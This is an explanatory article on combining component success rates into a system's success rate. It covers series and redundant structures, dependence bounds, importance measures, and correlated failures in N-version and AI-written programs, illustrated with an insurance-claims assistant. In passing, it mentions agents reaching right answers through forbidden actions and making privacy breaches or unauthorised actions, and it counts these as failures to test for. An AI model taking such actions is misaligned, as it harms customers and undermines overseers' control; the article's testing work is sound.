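# How the competence of components combines into the competence of a whole AI system

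## What does it mean for a part, and for a whole AI system, to be competent?

An integrated AI system is a set of parts, or components, that work together on one task. A component may be a model, a software tool, a sensor, a search service, an agent (a model that chooses and carries out actions) or a checker that inspects the output of other components. Each has its own job, and developers can test and score it separately. The people who depend on the system want to know what share of tasks the whole system gets right, and it is not obvious how to work that out from the component scores.

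An insurance-claims assistant might have four components. A document reader extracts names, dates and amounts from customers' forms and receipts. A retrieval service searches the insurer's files for the policy clauses that apply. A calculator works out the payment, and a writing model drafts the letter telling the customer the decision. Suppose the document reader gets 98% of fields right, the retrieval service finds a relevant clause for 95% of queries, the calculator has never made an arithmetic error and human graders approve 96% of the letters. What share of claims does the assistant settle correctly?

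These four illustrative scores are hard to combine because they count different things, and none is a share of claims. The reader's 98% is a share of fields, and one claim may have thirty fields. The retrieval score is a share of search queries. The writing score is a share of letters, and the graders may have judged the prose without knowing what the insurer owed the customer.

Insurers already run systems of this kind. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims over food that spoils in power cuts. Seven agents divide the work. They plan the workflow, protect the data, check the customer's coverage, match the claim to weather records, look for fraud, set the amount and write a summary for a human employee, who makes the payment decision. The same source reports an 80% cut in processing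 and settlement time, and Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports a fall from around seven days to less than one for claims under 500 Australian dollars. Neither figure measures how often the agents' recommendation is right. In Nemo the employee can still catch a wrong recommendation, but in Allianz's German pet insurance 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025.

### Capability and competence

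The short concept note *A Case for Competent AI Systems* (Karlapalem, 2023) distinguishes capability from competence, which discussions of AI often conflate. Capability is what a system is meant to be able to do, which its designers specify as a list of outcomes. Competence ("competency" in the note) is what the system actually does successfully. Poor implementation or thin testing can create a gap between the two. The claims assistant has the capability to settle water-damage claims if its specification includes them, but its competence at these claims depends on how successfully it settles them.

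Karlapalem illustrates the gap with a lawsuit. James Liebman, a guest at a Houston motel, walked into a closed glass door and was badly cut. On Karlapalem's reading, Liebman had the capability to avoid the door and believed he had the competence, but he failed to detect the glass.

The Supreme Court of Texas opinion in *Scott v. Liebman* (Greenhill, 1966) describes the case more usefully than the note does. Liebman had used the glass door several times over a day or two and knew how it worked. At about 9:30 one evening he left it open and went to his car for a road map. His wife felt cold and shut it. The room was bright and the parking area dim, which made the clear glass hard to see, and he walked back as though the door were still open. There was no evidence that he had used the door at night before. The majority held that his daytime experience was not enough to charge him with knowledge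 of the danger. Four justices dissented, arguing that any child who has looked into a lit room from a dark lawn knows how hard glass is to see. The court ordered a new trial.

Liebman's earlier successes all happened in daylight, so they were weak grounds for predicting what would happen after dark. His belief about the door was correct when he formed it but became outdated when somebody else acted. Components of an AI system are in the same position when their test conditions differ from their working conditions, or when they use information that another component has since changed. Competence is therefore what a component or system does successfully under stated conditions.

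Linguists and psychologists use the word in nearly the opposite way. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains that in cognitive science, competence is what a system knows and performance is what it does. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they seem to have the knowledge but lack the motor control to show it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. A model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. That sense suits a researcher who wants to know what a model could do with better prompting. An insurer needs the engineering sense, because it cannot settle a claim with an answer in a format that the calculator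 cannot read.

### Karlapalem's scheme

Karlapalem describes an AI system as one that models its environment, collects data from it, makes decisions, and repeats the cycle until it has finished its task. Its modules handle the world model, sensing, machine learning, planning, action and interfaces, and any module may contain another AI system. Karlapalem calls the competence of a single module micro-competence and the competence of the whole system macro-competence, and divides each into kinds.

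| Level | Kind | What it covers | Example from the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Representation | The form in which a component holds its picture of the world | Whether 03/04 on a receipt means March or April |
| Micro | Data | Source, quality, relevance and fitness of the input | A blurred photograph of a receipt |
| Micro | Algorithm | Quality and speed of the procedure | The method that ranks policy clauses |
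| Micro | Function | What the hardware can do | The resolution of a scanner |
| Macro | Flow | Data reaching the right component in time | The clause arriving before the calculator runs |
| Macro | Action | Choosing and carrying out actions that depend on one another | Sending the letter only after approval of the payment |
| Macro | Solution | Reaching the goal of the whole system | A correctly settled claim |

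Some of the micro-level kinds depend on a component's neighbours. Karlapalem's example of unfit data is a tool that requires its world model as logical facts but gets a map file. Even if the map is accurate, the tool cannot work. Testing a component on its own does not cover any of the three macro-level kinds. For flow, Karlapalem recommends workflows or formal models such as Petri nets, which are diagrams of how parallel processes pass through their states. Many production systems hard-code their flows or do not disclose them, which makes it hard to find where a failure began. Karlapalem also holds that the least competent component limits solution competence, but whether this is true depends on how the components are arranged.

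Modules also differ in whether an assessor can access them. An explicit component is one the assessor knows about and can test separately. A hidden component (Karlapalem's word is "implicit") lies inside another module or a piece of hardware. For example, the controller of a robot's hand may contain a machine-learning model that outsiders can't access, while the model that plans the robot's path is explicit. An insurer that buys its document reader from a supplier may not know that the reader contains a language model that guesses illegible words, and not knowing this limits what the insurer can claim about the whole assistant.

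Karlapalem describes two approaches. In the inside-out approach, an assessor establishes the competence of the modules and derives the system's competence from it. In the outside-in approach, a designer fixes the competence the system must have and then selects modules to meet it. An insurer works inside-out when it tries to predict from the four test scores how many settlements will be correct. It works outside-in when it decides that at most one payment in a hundred may be wrong and asks how good the reader must be.

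Karlapalem's note is a conceptual proposal. It contains no experiment and no formula for going in either direction between the competence of the parts and that of the whole, and Karlapalem leaves the calculation of competence to future research. The note supplies a vocabulary and one remark that points towards measurement. A stemmer, a program that reduces words to their stems, may have 92% accuracy, but Karlapalem defines its competence by the circumstances in which it performs best, not by the percentage alone.

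### What a success rate needs

Reliability engineers have a stricter version of that remark. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a "reliability triangle", in which a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated operational envelope (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) and documented evidence.

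A wrong payment is an obvious failure of the claims assistant. Pan and colleagues would also count unacceptable conduct, such as privacy breaches and unauthorised actions, so the assistant fails if it pays a claim correctly but sends the customer's file to a stranger. Handing a case to a human is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues count a handover as reliable behaviour when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, instead requires the specification to state whether a handover is acceptable. Zhao's rule seems safer for an insurer, since an assistant that handed over every awkward claim might hardly ever fail but save very little work. Zhao also distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one has occurred. Graders miss errors and disagree, and a new grading guide can change the measured failure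 rate even if the system hasn't changed.

For the conditions of use, software engineers have a more exact tool than a list of permitted inputs. An operational profile gives the frequency of each kind of request in actual use. With it one can define the failure probability, the chance that a component or system fails on one request drawn from its stated conditions of use:

failure probability = Σ P(x) · F(x)

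Here x is a kind of request, P(x) is the share of requests of that kind, and F(x) is the chance of failure on such a request. Zhao gives the version for a deterministic program, in which F(x) is always 0 or 1. Suppose the claims assistant fails on 2% of typed claims and 20% of handwritten ones. If nine claims in ten are typed, its failure probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 3.8%. If a storm brings in more handwritten claims, so that they make up half the total, the same software's failure probability rises to 11%.

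Actual test scores behave the same way. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, estimated the reliability of language models under different profiles. According to Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another in their evaluation, and changing the assumed mix of the two substantially changed its inferred reliability. The mixes were illustrative rather than drawn from records of use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also explain that accuracy is narrower than reliability because it is the proportion of correct answers on a fixed dataset, which may not resemble future requests. Their method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. They exclude workflows in which memory and tool use make one outcome depend on another, which is how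 many assembled systems work.

A count of known faults can't replace a failure probability either, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Developers who test a component to find faults also deliberately choose hard and suspicious cases, so the failure rate on those cases may be far from the rate in service.

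On evidence, Zhao gives an example of a complete statement for an imagined customer-support service that answers billing questions. The operator accepts a given version for one billing-dispute conversation only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. The statement applies to customers with a specified profile, for a limited period. By binomial arithmetic, 119 test conversations with no serious failures would just meet that threshold, if the conversations are independent, follow the profile and are graded correctly. The record should also include the test set-up. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the elements of what it calls the operational context: the means of access to the model, its settings, any auxiliary tools, the computing budget and the hardware.

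### When no part seems to have failed

Good component tests can still miss a requirement of the whole task. Pan and colleagues describe an assistant for maintenance technicians in which the retrieval component finds a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it and takes the wrong action. No component appears to have failed in isolation. Typical tests check whether the retrieved document is relevant to the query and whether the answer is faithful to the document, and both were true here. Neither test checks whether the procedure is still in force, which the task also required. The claims assistant could fail in the same way if it retrieved last year's policy wording. The clause would be relevant, the arithmetic correct and the letter clear, but the payment would be wrong.

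One could reply that the retrieval component did fail, because it should have returned the version in force. That is a reasonable way to assign the fault, and a good reason to add the requirement to the component's specification. But the requirement comes from the task of the whole system, so an assessor who starts from the component's existing test won't find it there. This is a reason to do some of the work outside-in, in Karlapalem's terms, before using any component score. A component can also fail without the whole system failing, for example if the document reader gets a customer's telephone number wrong and the settlement does not depend on it.

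An end-to-end test avoids the problem by running the assembled system on complete tasks and scoring the final result. When the tasks follow the operational profile, the share the system fails estimates its failure probability without assumptions about how the components affect one another. For agents, Pan and colleagues propose including ambiguous instructions and partial tool failures among the tasks, and recording the steps as well as the result, to catch right answers that came from forbidden actions.

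The estimate holds only for the configuration the testers ran. Pan and colleagues call for retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes. For the claims assistant, that could mean running hundreds of complete claims, each with a correct settlement worked out by an expert, every time the supplier updates the writing model. Rerunning one component's test takes much less work, which is why engineers would like to calculate the system's success rate from its components' scores.

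## How would a system's success rate follow from those of its parts?

Engineers have calculated system success rates from component success rates since the 1940s. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) describes the origin of one of the basic formulas. According to postwar reports, the first ten German V-1 missiles either exploded on the launch pad or came down too soon in the English Channel, although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician who joined the project as a consultant, worked out that if a system works only when every component works, then under certain assumptions its reliability is the product of the component reliabilities. A system with very many reliable components can therefore still be unreliable.

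This is the product rule, one case of a more general method. The method requires knowing which combinations of component failures make the system fail and how probable each combination is.

### The structure function

For any one request, give each component i a value xᵢ, which is 1 if the component does its job and 0 if it fails. The structure function φ takes all these values and returns 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. Four components can succeed or fail in 16 different patterns, and the structure function assigns a result to each. Rausand, in *Structure Analysis*, a set of lecture slides on reliability theory, gives it for three common arrangements:

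series (every component must succeed): φ = x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ

redundant (one success is enough): φ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ)

two-out-of-three: φ = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃

The series formula gives zero if any component fails, and the redundant formula gives zero only if all of them fail. The two-out-of-three formula counts the pairs in which both components succeed. When all three succeed, there are three such pairs, so the last term subtracts two to bring the result back to 1.

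Reliability engineers call the redundant arrangement "parallel", which can mislead people who build AI agents, because agents that run at the same time aren't always redundant. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) separates the two cases. If the workflow needs both agents' outputs, their success rates multiply as in a series, so two agents with success rates of 0.9 give 0.81. If either output is enough, the same two agents give 0.99.

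The step from patterns to probabilities is short. A component's success rate pᵢ is the average of xᵢ over many requests, and the system's success rate is the average of φ. When components fail independently, the average of a product equals the product of the averages. As Rausand, in *System of Independent Components*, shows, one can then put pᵢ in place of xᵢ:

series: p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

redundant: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

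two-out-of-three, equal rates: 3p² − 2p³

We can confirm the last formula by adding the probabilities of two cases. All three components succeed with probability p³, and exactly two succeed with probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is 3p² − 2p³.

### The claims assistant as a series

Suppose a claim is settled correctly only if all four components of the claims assistant do their jobs on it. The component scores given earlier were shares of fields, queries and letters, so the insurer first has to retest each component and measure the share of claims it handles correctly. Suppose the results are 0.98 for the document reader, 0.95 for the retrieval service, 0.999 for the calculator and 0.96 for the writing model. The change of unit matters a great deal because a document reader that got 98% of fields right would get only about 55% of claims entirely right, if each claim had thirty fields that all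 mattered and errors in them were independent.

The product rule gives 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.96, or about 0.893. Out of 1,000 claims, the assistant gets about 107 wrong, although its worst component fails on only 50.

What if the failures are not independent? The four rates alone still limit the answer, through what mathematicians call the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ system success rate ≤ the smallest pᵢ

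In 1,000 claims, the components fail on 20, 50, 1 and 40 claims respectively. If no claim suffers more than one failure, the assistant gets 111 claims wrong and its success rate is 0.889. If all the failures fall within the same 50 claims, it gets only 50 wrong and its success rate is 0.95. Any other overlap gives a rate between these two. Independent failures this infrequent seldom coincide, so the product of the components' success rates, 0.893, is close to the lower bound.

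If a system needs all four of its components to succeed, and each has a success rate of 0.75, the product of their rates is 0.316, but the system's success rate can be anywhere from 0 to 0.75. Out of 100 requests, each component fails on 25. The system fails on all 100 if no two components fail on the same request, and on only 25 if they all fail on the same ones.

When a few reliable components run in series, then, assuming independence can make the estimate only slightly too optimistic, by at most 0.4 percentage points for the claims assistant. It can make the estimate too pessimistic by more, since the true failure rate might be 5% when the product rule gives 10.7%. An insurer that wants a cautious figure can use 0.889, which requires no assumption about dependence. That figure is useful because the failure probabilities add up to only 0.111. A hundred components at 0.99 each look more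 reliable than the claims assistant's, but their failure probabilities add up to 1, so the lower bound on the system's success rate is 0, while the product rule gives 0.37. Long tasks with many steps have the same problem.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, gives the product rule with a warning that components are often not independent, because they share models, data, infrastructure or policies. Sharing tends to raise the success rate of a series above the product, because when failures fall on the same requests, fewer requests fail overall. It tends to lower the success rate of a redundant arrangement below what independence would predict.

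### When components can stand in for one another

Suppose the insurer adds a second retrieval service that finds the right clause for 90% of claims. If the two services fail independently, both miss on only 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of claims, so the pair succeeds on 99.5% and the whole assistant's success rate rises from 0.893 to 0.935. But if the second service misses every clause that the first one misses, the pair still fails on 5% of claims. Assuming independence overstated the success rate of the series by a fraction of a point, but here it can make the pair's failure rate look ten times too low. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* gives an example of services that might fail together, in which two providers in the same region use the same model and data source.

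The redundant formula also assumes that the system uses the right answer whenever one component has produced it. A wrong policy clause is usually harder to notice than a failed pump, because it looks much like a right one. If the two services return different clauses, something has to choose between them, and the calculation has to include how often that choice is right.

Designers often handle this by having three components vote. If each component succeeds with probability 0.9, they fail independently, and the voting step never fails, the majority is right with probability 3 × 0.9² − 2 × 0.9³ = 0.972. The table compares the three arrangements for components with this 0.9 success rate.

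| Three components at 0.9 | Worst possible dependence | Independent | Best possible dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 0.70 | 0.729 | 0.90 |
| Two-out-of-three, perfect vote | 0.85 | 0.972 | 1.00 |
| Redundant, perfect choice | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

In the worst case, the vote succeeds less often than a single component, because failures always come in pairs and two wrong answers outvote a right one on 15% of requests. Even with independent failures, the whole gain would disappear if the part that counts the votes went wrong on more than about 7% of requests. Voting also lowers the success rate when the components are usually wrong, so three independent components with success rates of 0.4 reach only 0.352.

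*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the two-out-of-three structure to language-model agents, with extra terms for the voter and for common causes of failure. Test data give only a plausible range for each agent's failure probability, so the paper's method evaluates the system at both ends of these ranges. The two results bound the system's failure probability because the structure is monotone, meaning that a higher failure probability for one agent never lowers the system's. For example, if all three agents had success rates between 0.85 and 0.95, failures were independent, and the voter made no errors, the system's success rate would be between 0.939 and 0.993.

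Safety standards also allow designers to make a reliable system from less reliable parts. They assign each function of a machine a safety integrity level, which corresponds roughly to a tolerable failure rate. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists approximate values. For functions that are used infrequently, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 runs from about one failure in 10 uses at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4. The car industry has its own scale from A to D, with about 10⁻⁷ failures an hour at level B and 10⁻⁸ at level D, which covers inadvertent airbag deployment. Because the levels apply to functions, designers can meet level D with two level B components, or level C with one A and one B, if the components are properly independent and redundant.

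If two level B components failed independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour would be 10⁻¹⁴, a million times below the level D rate. Under the rule, the pair counts as only a tenfold improvement, which leaves a wide margin for failures with a common cause. Lohn cautions that the levels are more than failure rates, and quotes an aviation standard that states that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified like that of a random hardware failure. Lohn also mentions that a system can reach a target without more reliable components by letting a human intervene or by restricting the conditions of use, for example by keeping autonomous vehicles in sunny, dry places.

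### Is a system only as good as its weakest component?

Karlapalem's claim that the least competent component limits the whole system has a long history. *Component/Part Application Analysis* (1977), a chapter in an engineering volume, reports that people used to explain reliability with the example of a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Making some links much stronger than the rest seemed pointless, and engineers tended to apply this reasoning to complex electronics.

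The claim is true as an upper bound for a series arrangement. The claims assistant can't succeed more often than its retrieval service, so its success rate can't exceed 0.95. This bound is useful when working outside-in. An insurer that wants 99% of claims settled correctly can rule out a document reader at 0.98, whatever the other components do. But the bound is usually too optimistic as an estimate, because the assistant would reach 0.95 only if the other components never failed on a claim that the retrieval service got right.

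In the claims assistant, the writing model can fail on a claim that the retrieval service handled perfectly, and such failures add to the system's total. In a chain under load, by contrast, the same load pulls on every link, so the weakest link breaks first and the strength of the others makes no difference.

*Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a simulated software team. Five language-model agents played a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality tester, and each project was scored on six functions the finished program should have. When Qwen Plus played all five roles, the team completed the project. The researchers then gave a weaker model, Qwen1.5 32b, one role at a time, and later more and more roles at once. Teams with several weak members did worse than the worst single replacement would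 suggest, and multiplying the separate effects matched the results well. For instance, if one replacement alone left 80% of the original performance and another left 70%, this product rule would predict 56% for both together, and the weakest-link rule 70%.

The one exception was a weak quality tester, which reduced completion but raised efficiency (lines of code per unit of text processed) because it sent less work back to the engineer. When all five members were weak, this gain partly offset the efficiency lost elsewhere.

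The experiment is good evidence against using the weakest link as an estimate, but weaker evidence for the product rule as an insurer would use it, because Xu and colleagues measured each member's effect inside the team and did not test whether scores from separate tests multiply. A weak engineer also made the project fail outright, so both rules predicted a completion rate near zero for any team that had one. Completion rates could distinguish the two rules only in teams with two or three weak members.

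Designers still use the weakest-link idea. In *Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict which agent in a team is weakest at a given type of task, let it make more attempts than the others, and choose among the answers by vote. They report an average accuracy of 82.2% on reasoning benchmarks. Under the product rule, the weakest component of a series is also the one to improve, so this success does not show that the weakest agent sets the team's success rate.

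The claim is false for redundant arrangements. Three components at 0.9 that reach 0.972 by voting do better together than any one of them does alone. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) works through an example with three independent components whose reliabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. In series they reach 0.903, which is below the weakest, and in parallel they reach 0.99998. Karlapalem allows for some of this, describing the competence of a system that contains other AI systems as cumulative and dependent on how their solutions rely on one another, which a structure function can express.

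### Which component is most worth improving?

A component's Birnbaum importance, named after the mathematician Zygmunt William Birnbaum, is the rate at which the system's success rate rises as that component's success rate rises, with the others held constant. Rausand's *Component Importance* gives two equivalent definitions for independent components. One is the system's success rate when the component always succeeds minus the system's success rate when the component always fails. The other is the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where the system succeeds if and only if this component does.

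In a series, a component is critical exactly when all the others succeed, so its Birnbaum importance is the product of the other success rates. The table gives the results for the claims assistant. The last column shows the improvement potential, Rausand's term for the gain from making the component perfect. It equals the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the component's failure probability.

| Component | Success rate | Birnbaum importance | Gain if perfect |
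|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 0.98 | 0.911 | 0.018 |
| Retrieval service | 0.95 | 0.940 | 0.047 |
| Calculator | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.001 |
| Writing model | 0.96 | 0.930 | 0.037 |

Both measures rank the retrieval service first, as they always do for the weakest component in a series. But the Birnbaum figures are nearly equal, because one extra percentage point of success in any component raises the system's success rate by about the same amount. The calculator can improve by only a tenth of a percentage point, so perfecting it would help about a fiftieth as much as perfecting the retrieval service. The table also shows that even with perfect retrieval, the assistant would still get 6% of claims wrong because of errors in its other components.

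Redundancy reverses the ranking, giving the most reliable component the highest Birnbaum importance. In Szajowski and Średnicka's example of three components in parallel, the importance is 0.002 for the component at 0.99 and 0.0004 for the one at 0.95. A redundant component matters only when all the others fail, which is most likely for the best component because the others are less reliable. The best component isn't always the one to improve, though, because another percentage point of success is usually harder to gain at 0.99 than at 0.95. Halving the failure probability of any one of the three would halve the system's failure probability.

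The decision therefore has to account for cost. Yang and Zhu model a series of agents whose reliability rises with the length of their responses, and ask how to divide a fixed budget of tokens, the small units of text that language models process. In the best division, one more token would raise the system's reliability by the same proportion whichever agent received it, among those that receive any. In their example of five agents and 12,000 tokens, the agents whose reliability rises slowly with length get more tokens. However, Yang and Zhu assume the curves that link length to reliability, so an insurer would have to measure its own.

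Rausand also suggests that an assessor can start with rough estimates for every component, then use the measure to find those with high importance and spend most of the effort on better data for them. The measure's definition as a rate of change no longer works when failures have common causes, because the system's success rate then depends on more than the separate component rates.

### How the mix of requests changes the answer

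Like the failure rates for typed and handwritten claims, the retrieval service's success rate of 0.95 holds only for one mix of requests. Suppose the service finds the right clause for 99% of easy claims and 79% of hard ones. If 80% of claims are easy, its success rate is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79, or 95%. If half are hard, its success rate is 89%. The product for the whole assistant then falls from 0.893 to 0.836, even if the other components' rates stay the same.

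The mix also affects the order of the calculation. *More Agents, More Reliable?* first works out the system's failure probability for each kind of request, then weights the results by the operational profile. Suppose each of the four components succeeds on 99% of easy claims and 79% of hard ones, in the 80/20 mix. Each then succeeds on 95% of claims overall, and multiplying the overall rates gives 0.95⁴, or 0.815. Multiplying within each kind gives 0.961 for easy claims and 0.390 for hard ones, for a weighted average of 0.846. If the components fail independently within each kind, 0.846 is correct, and 0.815 is too low because it ignores the concentration of failures on hard claims. Components with no direct influence on one another can thus fail together more often than chance would suggest, because the same requests are hard for all of them.

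### What the formulas assume

The formulas apply only when the system's structure is known. For the claims assistant, a series structure is only an approximation, because a misread telephone number need not spoil the settlement. An agent that decides during a task which tools to call may have a different structure for every request. Loops are even harder to model. If two agents work through K rounds and both must be correct in every round, Yang and Zhu give their joint reliability as (ρᵢρⱼ)ᴷ, where ρᵢ and ρⱼ are their individual success rates. A writer and a checker at 0.95 each would then have a joint reliability of 0.735 after three rounds. Developers usually add such loops so that later rounds can repair earlier mistakes. In a loop that does this, reliability rises with more rounds, but the formula predicts that it falls. The standard theory also requires a coherent structure, in which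 making a component succeed never makes the system fail.

A structure function requires every outcome to be pass or fail. Payments that are wrong by one dollar and by ten thousand dollars both count as 0, unless the insurer sets a tolerance. Szajowski and Średnicka contrast these binary systems with multistate systems, whose components can fail partially and keep working.

The success rates must also be stable, and the profile of requests must be known. A supplier's update can change a rate suddenly. Rausand's formulas for hardware show that three identical components in a two-out-of-three arrangement have a mean time to failure only five-sixths that of a single component, if each fails at a constant rate and stays failed. This is because, after one fails, both of the others have to keep working. Three agents in this arrangement could have the same problem if one stored a wrong fact in its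 memory and kept using it.

Finally, an exact answer requires knowing how the components depend on each other. Rausand describes independent components as ones that carry on as if nothing had happened when another fails. The claims assistant doesn't fit this description well, because its retrieval service searches with whatever the document reader has extracted. Multiplying the success rates still gives an exact answer if each rate is measured on claims where all the earlier components succeeded, since the probability of several successes is the first probability times the second given the first, and so on. Without such data, an assessor can use the lower bound for a series of a few reliable components. In a redundant arrangement, the extra components do not raise the lower bound, so an assessor needs evidence of how often the components fail together to show that the extra ones help.

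## What happens when parts fail on the same inputs?

Software engineers began to collect evidence on this question in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs redundant. A second pump is useful because two pumps usually wear out at different times, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first and fails on the same inputs. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. A computer runs all the versions on every input, and a vote decides the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that it stayed mostly within safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one.

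If the versions fail independently and rarely, the chance that a majority fails drops exponentially as the number of versions grows. Early arguments for the method relied on this calculation.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal version of the Launch Interceptor Program. The program checks a set of radar points against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to decide whether to launch a missile against an incoming threat. The students did not communicate, and every version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on one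 million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

The students wrote their programs separately, and each program was very reliable, but Knight and Leveson found that several of them failed together on far more inputs than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that later work by Knight and Leveson's team traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometric calculations.

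Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only whether the versions' failures were statistically independent. Their result means that nobody can safely calculate a group's failure rate by multiplying the versions' rates. It does not show whether a group is still better than one version.

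### How uneven difficulty makes versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee explained this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They considered all the versions that programmers might write from one specification, and defined θ(x) as the chance that a randomly picked version fails on input x. Harder inputs have a higher θ(x). The average of θ(x) over the operational profile is p, the failure probability of a randomly picked version.

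Now pick two versions separately. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) · θ(x), or θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is therefore the average of θ(x)². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The product rule gives only p², which leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so some dependence between failures is almost unavoidable. As with the easy and hard insurance claims, this can happen even if the teams never copy each other, share code or have any contact.

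Suppose each version fails half the time on the same 10% of inputs and never on the rest. Each version's failure probability is then 5%, and the product rule gives a 0.25% chance that two versions both fail. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2.5% of all inputs, or ten times the product rule's figure.

Voting brings no benefit when three versions each fail on half of the hard inputs, independently of one another, and hard inputs are 10% of the total and the only ones that cause failures. At least two of the three then fail on half of the hard inputs, so the vote fails on 5% of all inputs, the same as a single version. If failures were independent across all inputs, the vote would fail on only 0.7%. If each version failed on 60% of hard inputs, the vote would fail on 65% of them, which is worse than one version. But if each version failed 20% of the time on a quarter of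 all inputs, it would still fail on 5% overall, and the vote would reduce that to 2.6%. The value of voting therefore depends on how concentrated the failures are as well as how many there are.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that come from different development processes, as Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, explain. Each process, A and B, has its own pattern of difficulty:

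P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair fails together less often than it would if failures were independent. In the example above, if the 10% of inputs that are hard for process A did not overlap with the 10% that are hard for process B, the two versions would never fail together.

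### Which way the estimate is wrong

Let two components have failure probabilities a and b, and let c be the covariance of their failures, meaning the extra chance that both fail beyond a · b. Then

redundant pair fails: a · b + c

series pair succeeds: (1 − a)(1 − b) + c

For fixed individual rates, positive dependence therefore lowers the redundant pair's success rate and raises the series pair's by the same amount, c. In the example with 10% hard inputs, c is 2.25 percentage points, so the redundant pair succeeds on 97.5% of inputs instead of 99.75%, and the series pair succeeds on 92.5% instead of 90.25%.

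Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to express c through the correlation ρ between the two components' errors:

c = ρ · √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

When failure rates are low, even a weak correlation between two parts' failures can make them fail together much more often. For the claims assistant's two retrieval services, a correlation of 0.08 doubles the share of claims on which both miss the right clause, from 0.5% under independence to 1.0%. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to 2.5%.

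### Programs written by AI

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, which has revived interest in whether versions fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts at the original specification, and kept the original entry test of 200 cases and the million random inputs. Forty-eight versions passed the entry test. Of these, 27 never failed on the million inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469.

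Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. The gap was much wider among the 13 versions written in the same language, Pascal, which had 419 coincident failures when fewer than three were expected.

Many of the faulty versions contained the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. Ambiguous wording in the specification caused a smaller group of failures. One agent could not have reliably prevented these by being more careful.

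The experiment covers one task, with one run per configuration. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest-style programming problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests. For each remaining pair of solutions, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each solution's failures fell at random among the tests. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

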